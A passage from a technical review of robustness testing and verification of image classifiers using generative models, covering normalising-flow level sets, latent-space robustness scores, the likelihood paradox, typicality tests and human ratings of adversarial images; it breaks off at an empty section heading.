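*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a normalising flow that avoids both problems. The flow is piecewise linear and its Jacobian determinant is constant, so a limit on latent density is also a limit on pixel density.

Most of the work happens in additive coupling layers, which come from an early flow called NICE. Each layer splits its input into two parts and computes

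y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

where m is a small ReLU network. The derivatives form a triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal, so the determinant is 1 whatever m has learned. To invert the layer, the program subtracts m(y₁) from y₂. Because one part passes through unchanged, the flow needs several layers with different splits. Between them, Abu Zaid and colleagues insert invertible linear maps, which mix the coordinates and also have constant determinants.

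They also replace the Gaussian prior. Under a Gaussian, a density level set is a round ball, and describing it takes a quadratic condition that a linear solver cannot handle. Under a Laplace distribution, the log-density falls in proportion to the l_1 norm, so the level sets are l_1 balls, which have flat faces. With 100 numbers such a ball has 2¹⁰⁰ faces, but a solver needs only 201 linear conditions if it introduces one extra variable aᵢ for each number:

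−aᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every i, and a₁ + … + a₁₀₀ ≤ r

The central result follows from the change-of-variables formula. Let r(q) be the radius that a share q of random codes falls within. Then the densest set of images that contains a share q of the model's probability is

{G(z) : ‖z‖₁ ≤ r(q)}

To limit the search by likelihood, a developer chooses q, looks up the radius r(q) from the distribution of the norm, and joins the flow to the classifier. The solver then searches for a code within that radius that makes the classifier misbehave. If it finds one, the flow turns the code into an image. An autoencoder condition can also exclude noise, but only a flow lets the developer state how much of the distribution the proof covers.

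The experiments used MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, with one flow per digit and classifiers of about 90% accuracy. Abu Zaid and colleagues first asked whether a classifier is always confident when it answers 7 or 8. They defined confidence as the digit's score minus a tenth of the sum of the other scores. Without the flow, the solver returned images of noise, but when they restricted the search to the densest 1% of each digit's distribution, it returned a recognisable 7 and 8 that the classifier was unsure about.

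The second question was whether the classifier is overconfident about unusual inputs. The researchers searched the tail of the distribution, leaving out the last 1% because it extends to infinity. The unrestricted search again produced noise that the classifier confidently called a 0 or a 9. The restricted search produced odd-looking zeros and nines, which the classifier labelled reasonably but with too much confidence. These images are more useful to a developer, although the evidence is a few pictures and the researchers' own judgement of them.

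They also measured how long successful proofs take. Marabou, a deductive verifier, and ERAN, which uses abstract interpretation, both finished within seconds for classifiers of up to 15 layers, and their running time grew in proportion to depth. Larger input sets were harder to verify, and Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a set that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds. Even these sets covered only part of the densest 1%, because the shapes ERAN uses cannot represent an l_1 ball exactly.

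### How much of the distribution a proof can cover

The densest 1% is a small part of the data, and the classifier's accuracy limits how much more a proof of correctness can cover. If a set contains a share q of a class's images and the classifier gets all of them right, its accuracy on that class must be at least q. A classifier with 90% accuracy on a class therefore cannot be right on every image in a set that contains 99% of that class.

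The largest set without errors may be much smaller than the accuracy suggests. In the modified two-dimensional example, x₂ varies only a tenth as much as x₁. The generator for the positive class has determinant 0.1 everywhere, so its density level sets also come from balls around the origin of latent space. The classifier sign(x₁ + 10x₂) is right about 92% of the time, but its errors begin 1.41 from the origin, and a ball of that radius holds only 63% of the codes.

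The gap grows quickly with dimension. Suppose the errors lie beyond a flat boundary in latent space, as they do here, and the prior is Gaussian. If the latent code has 10 numbers, the 99% ball is free of errors only when the classifier's error rate is below about 7 in 10 million. With 512 numbers, the rate must be below roughly 1 in 10¹³⁰. A proof over a level set fails if even one code in the set causes an error, however rarely the generator would produce that code, just as robust accuracy counts one error anywhere in a norm ball as a failure.

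Solvers make this worse because they tend to return extreme points. Abu Zaid and colleagues found that their counterexamples often lay near the corners of the l_1 ball, where one number is large and the others are close to zero, and that such codes often produced images unlike the data. Under a standard Laplace prior with 100 numbers, the ball containing the densest 1% of the probability has a radius of about 78. The average magnitude of each number is 1, so a corner of that ball has one number about 78 times the average. The density there is as high as anywhere else on the boundary, but such a code would almost never have come up in the flow's training.

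They reduced the problem by using a prior in which the l_1 norm follows a log-normal distribution that does not grow with the number of dimensions. By the same calculation, a corner of the densest 1% is then still about 28 times larger than average. This prior also fitted full-size MNIST better than the Laplace or Gaussian prior did. It leaves a tiny hole in the level set around the origin, which they ignored because it contains almost no probability.

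The flow's design also has drawbacks. A linear map that mixes all n coordinates needs about n² parameters, which is 10,000 for these digits but nearly 23 billion for an ImageNet photograph. Abu Zaid and colleagues also know of no proof that flows of this kind can approximate every distribution. The level-set result also implies that the flow's level sets are each in one piece, because a continuous map turns a ball into a connected set, but some distributions have their highest densities in separate places. If people write a 7 either with or without a crossbar and seldom anything in between, the true level set may have two parts. The flow has to connect them, and the solver can pick an image from the connecting region.

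### Likelihood as a measure of robustness

Evaluators who do not need a proof can search with gradients and use likelihood to set the limit. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, start from random noise that leaves the prior unchanged. A code l becomes

l′ = (l + ε·ν) / √(1 + ε²)

where ν is a fresh random code and ε sets the strength of the noise. Adding the noise raises the variance of each number from 1 to 1 + ε², and the division brings it back to 1. If l comes from the prior, so does l′.

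The attacker then replaces the random noise with the worst step whose likelihood is at least a given value. Since the noise is Gaussian, this likelihood depends only on the length of the step, so the permitted codes again form a latent ball. The ball is centred on l/√(1 + ε²) instead of l, so the code shrinks by 10.6% before the search begins when ε = 0.5, and by 29.3% when ε = 1. This shrinkage partly offsets an attack's tendency to make codes longer and therefore less likely.

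Buzhinsky and colleagues define two scores on this basis. The first, severity, is the average length of the shortest step that causes an error. The second is the share of inputs that have no error within a fixed length. They compute each score separately for random generated images and for reconstructions of real images, and use plain accuracy on both kinds of image as a baseline. They divide every length by the square root of the number of dimensions, so that a random code has a length of about 1.

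A separate generative model was trained for each class in three tasks: MNIST digits, photographs of faces labelled female or male, and photographs of bedrooms and churches. The table compares an ordinary classifier with one trained on images with visible Gaussian noise. The distances are average severities in l_2, scaled in the same way, and the latent distances are for reconstructions with ε = 0.5.

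| Task | Training | Accuracy | Distance to an error in pixel space | Distance to an error in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.089 | 0.330 |
| Digits | With noise | 99.1% | 0.170 | 0.332 |
| Faces | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| Faces | With noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| Bedrooms and churches | Ordinary | 98.0% | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| Bedrooms and churches | With noise | 93.5% | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

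Training with noise made the distance to the nearest error found two to five times as large in pixel space, but hardly changed it in latent space. Across the face and scene classifiers, the latent scores rose with ordinary accuracy. These distances are upper estimates, since a better search might find closer errors. Nobody labelled the altered images, so some of the changed answers counted as errors may be correct.

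The face images also show that a likelihood limit can't guarantee images without visible flaws. With ε = 0.5, roughly half of the altered images had such flaws, although their codes were more likely under the prior than the original codes. The altered codes were more likely because they were shorter. Shrinking reduces a code's length from 1 to 0.894, and a step of 0.097 then brings it back to 0.991 at most. The images looked better at ε = 1.

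### Soft limits

A threshold treats every code inside it alike and rules out everything beyond it. The alternative is to make unlikely inputs costly. Andi Zhang, Mingtian Zhang and Damon Wischik proposed such a method in 2024. As Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, restate it, the attacker draws samples from a density that is the product of two others:

p_adv(x′) ∝ p_vic(x′) · p_dis(x′)

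The first factor is high where the classifier makes the desired mistake, and the second is high for inputs similar to the original x. The program draws a sample by taking gradient steps that raise the product, adding a little random noise at each step.

The choice of p_dis determines what kind of image the method produces. If p_dis is proportional to exp(−c‖x′ − x‖²), it is a Gaussian in pixel space centered on the original image, which acts like a norm ball without a sharp cutoff. The 2024 method, AdvPP, can instead use a density learned by a generative model. Human ratings of its images are in a later section.

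In the two-dimensional example, suppose the attacker gains a reward of k for every unit by which x₁ + 10x₂ falls. With a standard Gaussian in pixel space centred on (1, 0.1), the highest point of the product moves by −k in x₁ and −10k in x₂. The classifier's answer changes once k reaches about 0.02, after a step of 0.20 that is almost entirely in x₂. With the generator's density, the highest point moves by k standard deviations in each coordinate, and the answer does not change until k reaches 1. By then x₁ has fallen from 1 to 0, a change that people would see.

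A large enough gain in the other factor can always outweigh a soft limit, though. With k = 3, x₁ can fall to −2 under the learned density, which is at or beyond the typical value for the other class. The evaluator has to choose how to weight the two factors, and no weighting guarantees that an image stays plausible or keeps its label.

Zhang and colleagues use the pixel-space Gaussian to train classifiers, so their results concern small random changes rather than plausible images. They measure probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation leaves the answer correct. For a CIFAR-10 network at the largest noise level, their method achieved 80.6% on this measure, compared with 77.0% for adversarial training with PGD. Against a PGD attack, their method's accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training.

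Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that the probability of an error is usually more relevant to safety, while the worst case matters for security. Using the probability also avoids the problem of a single bad latent code, because an error that the distribution almost never produces hardly affects the result. But when an evaluator averages over everything a generator produces, the measure no longer describes small changes. For example, the noise used by Buzhinsky and colleagues preserves the prior, so average accuracy should be the same on reconstructions with and without noise.

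### Real inputs that the generator misses

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof or score for generated inputs applies to real inputs only as far as the generator reproduces them. If the generator produces images that never occur, the verifier can reject a good classifier. A proof can also succeed even though the classifier gets some real images wrong, if the generator cannot produce those images.

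A developer can partly answer this objection by inspecting each counterexample to see which model is at fault. The classifier needs work if it labels a clear 7 as a 1, while the generator needs work if the image is a smudge that resembles no digit. This is an advantage over pixel-space counterexamples, which are nearly always noise and so are of little use for predicting how the classifier will behave in use.

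Inspection helps only when the verifier finds a counterexample. A successful proof gives the developer nothing to inspect, and it is then that missing images matter most. Suppose that a developer has proved that a classifier labels every image in a set S correctly as class c. Real images of that class can cause errors only if they lie outside S, so

error rate on class c ≤ share of real images of class c outside S

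With a flow, the developer can estimate the right-hand side by encoding test images not used to train the flow and counting how many codes fall outside the radius. If the flow fits the data well, a proof for the densest 99% limits the error rate to about 1%, while a proof for the densest 1% limits it only to 99%. The count is necessary because flows do not always fit well. Abu Zaid and colleagues compared the actual lengths of encoded digits with the lengths expected under their priors, and found mismatches among the shortest codes, which define the densest 1%.

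This bound is useless for a generator with short codes. Almost no real photograph lies exactly on a 10-dimensional surface in pixel space, so nearly all of them fall outside S. The developer would also need to prove that the classifier gives the same answer for each photograph and its reconstruction.

The test images must also come from the conditions in which the classifier will work. If the classifier, the generator and the test images all share one source, they may all lack the same kinds of input. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the network that defines the permitted inputs on different data from the classifier, preferably with a different architecture. Fijalkow and Gupta found that accuracy dropped once their GANs had also been trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, which shows how much the choice of training data can matter.

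## Why a likely input need not be realistic

Likelihood limits assume that if a generative model has learned the data distribution, an input with a high likelihood should look like real data. Buzhinsky and colleagues give generative models' ability to mimic the data distribution as the main motivation for their latent-space scores. The assumption is sound for inputs drawn at random from a good model, but it can fail for inputs found by a search, because likelihood is a density, and a region of high density can be so small that it contains almost none of the probability. In practice, models also assign high densities to images unlike anything in their training data, and a search for classifier errors tends to find images that the generator rendered incorrectly.

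### Density and probability mass

The probability that a random code falls in a small region is the density there multiplied by the region's volume. In high dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance from the origin that it outweighs density. Take a standard Gaussian prior over 512 numbers. A random code has a length of about √512 ≈ 22.6, and the origin is denser than a point at that length by a factor of

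exp(½ · 512) = e²⁵⁶ ≈ 10¹¹¹

Ninety-nine percent of random codes have a length between 20.8 and 24.5, so samples come from a thin shell. The codes with the highest probability density lie in the nearly empty space inside that shell. A ball with half the shell's radius has only 1/2⁵¹² of the volume of a ball with the full radius, and a random code lands in it less than once in 10⁷⁰ draws.

A density level set includes the space around the origin, although the generator practically never received codes from there in training. The ball that holds 99% of codes has a radius of 24.3, and a search confined to it can move all the way to the origin. The images produced there depend on the network. *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) tested the claim that generators produce faulty images near the origin. A GAN trained on celebrity photographs, with codes of 200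 numbers, still produced very noisy images that resembled faces. The paper suggests that the origin may work fairly well because the training codes surround it.

### Typical sets

A distribution's entropy H is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. The typical set contains the points whose value of −log p(x) is close to this average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For a standard Gaussian over n numbers, the condition becomes ½|‖z‖² − n| ≤ ε, which describes the shell. It excludes points whose density is too high or too low, whereas a likelihood threshold excludes only those whose density is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a Gaussian in pixel space centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but no sample looks like it.

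They turned the definition into a test of whether a batch of M images came from a given model:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. (This worked better than averaging over images that the model generated.)
2. Draw many batches of M images from real data held back from training, and record how far each batch's average lies from H.
3. Set ε so that 99% of these batches fall within it.
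4. Reject a new batch if its average differs from H by more than ε.

They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The test rejected 42% of batches of two SVHN images and every batch of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The test failed on other combinations of training and test data. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave images of letters almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letters. With a flow trained on celebrity faces, the average for CIFAR-10 images was closer to H than the average for unseen faces.

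The test is also weak for small batches, which makes it hard to check attacked images because a search produces them one at a time. Even in a large batch, images that are too likely can cancel out images that are too unlikely, since the test uses only the average.

### Unrealistic members of the typical set

In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from a given distribution P, and argues that neither probability nor typicality captures this. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. Typicality does not solve the problem, because if the coin is exactly fair, every sequence has the same probability. So −log₂ P equals the entropy of 1,000 bits for every sequence, and the typical set contains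 them all, including all heads.

Gaussian distributions have the same weakness, because typicality restricts only the norm. If the Gaussian describes an image, an optimiser can meet the condition by adjusting the contrast, without making the pixels look any more like independent noise. In a latent space of 512 numbers, the code (22.6, 0, …, 0) lies in the middle of the shell, but the chance that a random code contains a number that large is about 1 in 10¹¹⁰. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) shows that, with two large image generators, a code of the most likely norm could still make generation fail. The paper also examined codes obtained by inversion, the usual starting point for attacks on a diffusion model's noisy codes. Many of them reproduced the original image well but failed a statistical test for Gaussian noise, so an attack may start from an atypical code.

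A set containing nearly all of a model's samples can also contain many unrealistic images. Theis explains this by counting. If the typical set allows −log₂ P to exceed the entropy H by t bits, it can have up to 2^(H+t) members, so each extra bit of tolerance can double its size. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, a tolerance of 0.01 bits per value adds up to about 31 bits. Images that together make up only 1% of a model's samples could then outnumber all its other images by more than ten million to one, if each is about 31 bits less probable than the others. Random sampling rarely produces one of these images, but a search may find them because it does not choose at random.

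Theis argues that probability and typicality both fail because they describe x on the assumption that it came from P, whereas an evaluator wants to find out whether it did.

### Comparing probability with complexity

As an alternative, Theis proposes a score that he calls a universal critic:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A high score means that x is unrealistic. For 1,000 fair tosses, the first term is always 1,000. A random-looking sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its score is close to zero. A few dozen bits are enough to describe "always heads", so that sequence scores above 900. A flat grey image also gets a high score under a distribution of photographs, even if P gives it a high probability, because its description is still shorter than the first term.

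The score compares P with every other process that a program could simulate, and gives simple processes more weight. Up to a constant, −U(x) is the logarithm of the probability that P, rather than one of the others, produced x. A single photograph copied from the training data counts as realistic, since describing it takes about as many bits as describing any other photograph.

No program can compute K(x) exactly. Theis cites work by Serrà and colleagues, who in effect replaced K(x) with the size of the image after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG file. This greatly improved the detection of unrelated images. But an evaluator needs a score that still works when an optimiser searches for inputs that satisfy it, and Theis leaves open whether a compression-based score could be made robust enough for that.

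### The likelihood paradox

A likelihood limit often fails to exclude even unrelated images, because they can have high likelihoods. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers higher likelihoods than its training images, although it never generates anything like a house number. In earlier experiments that Nalisnick and colleagues cite, a model of clothing images gave an entirely black image the highest density of all the inputs tested. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox.

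*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) compares several scores on the same flows. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC). For a single score, this is the probability that a random image of the kind the flow was trained on scores higher than a random unrelated image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each column names the flow's training data set first.

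| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Likelihood corrected for compressed size | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

Likelihood alone is higher for the house number than for the CIFAR-10 image in 94% of pairs. A diffusion model did no better, with an AUC of 0.064. In the last column, where the flow was trained on the simpler images, the paradox disappears and the compression correction makes detection worse.

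Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the paradox to typicality. They argue that the house numbers, like the grey image under the Gaussian, lie in a region of high density outside the typical set. This is consistent with the model never generating them. But it cannot explain why CIFAR-10 images had typical likelihoods under the flow trained on celebrity faces.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density would not measure how normal an input is, even under a perfect model, because it depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. By the change-of-variables formula, applying an invertible function f to every input lowers the density where f spreads inputs apart and raises it where f squeezes them together. This loses no information, but it can change which inputs have higher density. Some choice of f makes the density the same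 everywhere, and then every input passes both a likelihood threshold and a typicality test. They also prove that changing a single coordinate is enough to give the inputs almost any chosen set of densities.

One example is a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with about one white pixel in a thousand. People would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but they have the same density as the dark ones, because the white pixels lie within a tiny range of colours and the dark ones spread over a range a thousand times larger. The true density singles out a particular dark grey that people would hardly notice.

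A Gaussian latent space doesn't remove this ambiguity. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for any two points, some invertible function swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Two generators can therefore turn the same Gaussian prior into the same distribution of images, even though a particular image has a code near the origin in one and far from it in the other. A proof that covers 1% of a flow's distribution still covers 1% after a change of coordinates, but the images that count as the densest 1% may change.

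Le Lan and Dinh suggest removing the dependence on coordinates by dividing the density by a second density that describes the anomalies, since a change of coordinates affects both equally. The universal critic is a ratio of this kind. In practice, this requires guessing what the anomalies look like, which is hard for an evaluator searching for unknown failures.

Kamkari and colleagues explain the paradox by the number of dimensions in which each kind of data varies. Suppose a model in three dimensions consists of two Gaussian clusters. The main cluster has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 10⁻⁷ in the third. The other cluster, which produces only one sample in a million, has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10⁻⁷ in the other two. The density at a cluster's centre is proportional to its share of the samples divided by the product of its standard deviations. The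 rare cluster produces a millionth of the samples but is ten million times narrower in one direction, so its centre is about ten times denser.

House numbers vary in fewer ways than the photographs in CIFAR-10, so a model can give them a high density and still almost never produce one. This cannot happen with data that vary in more ways than the training images, because a region of high density would then hold a lot of probability and the model would produce samples from it. This explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. It also suggests accepting an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high. The last row of the table shows the results of this test. They are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each error rate, which nobody can choose without examples of the unrelated images.

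Kamkari and colleagues object that the other two explanations assume the two kinds of data overlap, whereas probably no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Le Lan and Dinh had already replied that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density under both distributions. The explanations are largely compatible. Dimension best explains the direction of the paradox, but it doesn't make density independent of coordinates, and the remedy based on it separates CIFAR-10 from faces only moderately well.

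The problem has persisted across several generations of models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator, can fail catastrophically at recognising unrelated images. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes the paradox as the main limit on likelihood scores. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) restores the expected order by distorting each input before the flow scores it, applying more distortion to inputs that are less similar to stored training examples. The method works even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the useful information comes from the comparison with stored examples and little from the flow's likelihood of the image.

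### GANs and their training images

If an image must be typical to be plausible, real images should be typical. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested this on GANs whose images look highly realistic. A GAN does not assign likelihoods to images, so they assumed that each image is a generator output plus a little Gaussian noise, and estimated its likelihood by sampling many latent codes that might have produced it. They estimated the entropy from generated images and set the tolerance so that 95% of sets of 50 generated images counted as typical. For every GAN they studied, the training images fell outside the typical set, and images of house numbers were sometimes closer to it than the training images were.

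The size of the gap depends on the assumed noise, because the calculation penalises every difference between an image and the closest generator output. In a simpler experiment that doesn't depend on the assumed noise, Friedman and Weiss searched for the code that best reproduced each image. For generated images, the search found a nearly identical copy. For training images, the error was about ten times larger, and the best match to a photograph of a bird was a realistic picture of a different bird. A GAN trained only on herons reproduced many images of sports cars about as accurately as images of herons, by keeping the background and leaving out the car.

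A GAN can produce convincing samples even if its density describes real images poorly. An evaluator who accepts only images typical for such a GAN would therefore reject the photographs the GAN was trained on.

### The densest images of a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. Their sampler runs as usual until it reaches a chosen noise level, then follows a deterministic path that, for Gaussian data, ends at the most probable image consistent with the noisy one. Real images are not Gaussian, but the method still found images with much higher densities than ordinary sampling did. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples at any noise level had a higher likelihood than the corresponding high-density image.

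These unrealistic images were blank when the sampler switched at high noise, drawn like cartoons when it switched at moderate noise, and blurred when it switched at low noise. The models had learned from photographs of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, and the training data contained no cartoons. Latent diffusion models behaved similarly.

Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 faces with seven levels of blur, likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its PNG file. The correlation would probably be lower among ordinary photographs, which vary less in blur. Even so, an attack that rewards likelihood instead of merely requiring a minimum can raise the reward by removing detail.

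### How a search selects defects

Even a generator whose images are nearly all realistic can mislead an evaluator, because classifiers fail more often on defective images. Suppose 1% of generated images are defective, and the classifier fails on 50% of these and 0.1% of the realistic ones. Out of 10,000 random images, it fails on 50 of the 100 defective ones and about 10 of the 9,900 realistic ones. So about 83% of the failures are defective images, and the measured error rate of 0.6% is six times the rate on realistic images.

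If d is the share of defective images and the classifier's error rates are a on defective images and b on sound ones, the share of failures due to defects is

da / (da + (1 − d)b)

Defects account for a larger share of failures as the classifier improves, reaching 98% if the error rate on images without defects falls to 0.01%. The assumed defect rate of 1% is not especially pessimistic, since 4 of the 100 generated digits that Fijalkow and Gupta checked were defective.

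The bias matters more when the evaluator searches for failures. Suppose an evaluator tries 100 independent codes for each test image and counts the image as a failure if any of them causes an error. With the original figures, robust accuracy is 55%, but it would be 91% if only sound images counted. In practice, neighbouring codes are not independent, but a gradient-based search examines far more than 100 codes and moves towards those that raise the classifier's loss.

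Defects can also fill whole regions of latent space. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) attacked generators that make images from text. They changed random codes until a classifier no longer recognised the requested object, and found connected regions where the generator consistently produced distorted images, whatever the text. They describe these codes as non-outliers, although the attack could change each number by up to 1, and that limit would not by itself keep a code inside the shell.

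They also met the reverse problem when they searched for failures of the generator. At first, most of the images they found were sound pictures that the classifier had misread. They then combined several classifiers, including one trained only on the outlines of objects, to make classification more robust, and people attributed over 80% of the resulting failures to the generator. A search through a generator and a classifier together finds failures in whichever is easier to break, and the loss alone doesn't show which one failed.

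### Repairs and what they exclude

The simplest fix is to keep the search in the shell, for example by rescaling the code to a length of 22.6 after every step. Allowing any length between 20.8 and 24.5 instead excludes only 1% of random codes. But fixing the length removes just one of 512 degrees of freedom, and codes such as (22.6, 0, …, 0) are still allowed.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) uses a stricter version of this idea for a different purpose. The method adjusts a diffusion model's starting noise to raise a reward, such as another network's rating of how attractive the image is. It also adds a penalty to prevent unnatural images by keeping the noise in the high-probability region of the Gaussian. The search has the same structure as an attack, with the reward in place of the classifier's loss.

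*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty was not enough. Asked for a fly, the method produced an image that was rated highly for attractiveness but contained no fly. When the reward was for darkness, the images turned almost completely black and lost the white cat in the request. Zhai and colleagues argue that limiting the noise cannot control the image, because a small change in the noise can change the image a lot. They instead penalise images that move away from what the model would have produced from the original noise. People preferred the resulting images in about 80% of head-to-head comparisons, though the rewards were lower. Similarly, an evaluator who used this penalty would find fewer errors. Some of the missed errors would be real, since a realistic image can differ greatly from the original.

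Adding more statistical tests of the code also has a limit, because each test excludes some real samples. Theis gives the example of a sequence of coin tosses that alternates perfectly between heads and tails. It looks suspicious, and a test for that exact pattern would reject it. But any other sequence of the same length is equally improbable, so an evaluator who tested for every specific pattern would reject them all.

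Truncation instead uses only codes whose numbers are small, where many generators make their cleanest images. (The next section gives its measured effects.) If it reduced defects from 1% to 0.1% in the example above, their share of the failures would fall from 83% to 33%. But truncation works against the first repair. If all 512 numbers must lie between −1 and 1, a typical code has a length of 12.2, far inside the shell, and the untruncated prior would produce a code with every number in that range about once in 10⁸⁵ draws. The truncated generator also produces less varied inputs, so a test can miss unusual but genuine ones that the generator makes only from larger numbers, and a classifier may well fail on those.

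The remaining repair is to check the images themselves, with a second network or with people. If a check removed 90% of defective images and wrongly removed 5% of sound ones, the example would be left with 5 defective failures and about 9 sound ones, so defects would still account for 35%. The loss of coverage may be worse than 5%, because a check trained on ordinary images is most likely to reject unusual ones. If the search can use the check's gradients, it may also find images that both networks get wrong.

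Applying the check only after the search avoids that last problem, but many searches stop at the first error. If the check rejects that image, the same latent ball may still contain a valid image that the classifier gets wrong. The evaluator therefore can't record the test image as a success for the classifier, and has to continue the search or leave the result undecided.

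## Whether people find the generated inputs realistic

Researchers ask people to check generated images in two ways. Some ask whether an image looks modified, which measures how realistic it is. Others ask what the image shows, which tests whether it is valid (recognisable as belonging to the task's domain) and whether it has kept the label of the original image. The same image can fail one check and pass the other. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that an altered photograph of a dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

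### Ratings of attacked photographs

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether six attacks meet the realism condition in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Each attack started from the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs and targeted a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist l_∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Three attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack and ACA both change latent codes. DiffAttack uses the diffusion model's internal attention maps to preserve the layout, and ACA limits the total change to 0.1. AdvPP is the soft-limit method described earlier.

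The 346 participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting people for paid studies. Each first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. They then rated 100 images, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half the images were unaltered photographs and the other half came from a single attack. Six further images served as attention checks.

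An ordinary significance test cannot show that altered and real images look alike, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. It starts from the assumption that the average ratings differ by more than a margin Δ, and an attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions, leaving

−Δ ≤ μ_real − μ_altered ≤ Δ

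They set Δ to 0.2 after drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. No group's average rating of the real images differed from the overall average by more than 0.19, so a gap of 0.2 is comparable to the variation between groups of raters.

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
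| cAdv | Colour | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the attacks came close to passing. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, was more than five times the margin. The p-value for the upper limit was about 1 in every experiment, which is strong evidence that the true gap is larger than 0.2, so small samples do not explain the failures.

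The diffusion-based attacks left visible traces. DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, which made some textures unnaturally smooth and damaged any writing in the picture. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed background objects. Participants were told that unusually sharp edges were a sign of modification, which probably made them more likely to judge AdvPP's images as modified. ACA in effect produced new images that only vaguely resembled the originals, with an abstract main object and little background detail.

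ACA's result is most relevant to the latent ball, because ACA is the attack that explicitly limits the change in latent space. A limit of 0.1 did not keep its images close to the originals. However, participants did not rate photographs that had passed through the diffusion model without an attack, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much of the change came from reconstruction errors and how much from the search. The search may also have fooled the sampler instead of the classifier. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note this ambiguity in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, for attacks that optimise through all of a diffusion model's steps.

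AdvPP and ACA also made participants less sure about the real photographs. Real images averaged 0.59 and 0.72 in those two experiments, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the others, and participants spent over eight seconds on each image instead of about six. The gap between the real and altered images' ratings is therefore a better measure than the altered images' rating alone. By that measure, ACA did slightly better than SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, even though SemAdv's images had a higher average rating.

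Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how real its images look, but their figures suggest a trade-off. Across the six attacks, the rank correlation between success rate and the altered images' average rating is −0.83, although six attacks are too few for a firm conclusion. A seventh experiment fits the same pattern. Its attack makes images against several other networks and chooses the smallest change that fools a further set of networks. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the ResNet-50. Those images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for the real ones, and this gap of 1.01 meant that the attack also failed the equivalence test.

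### What the ratings leave open

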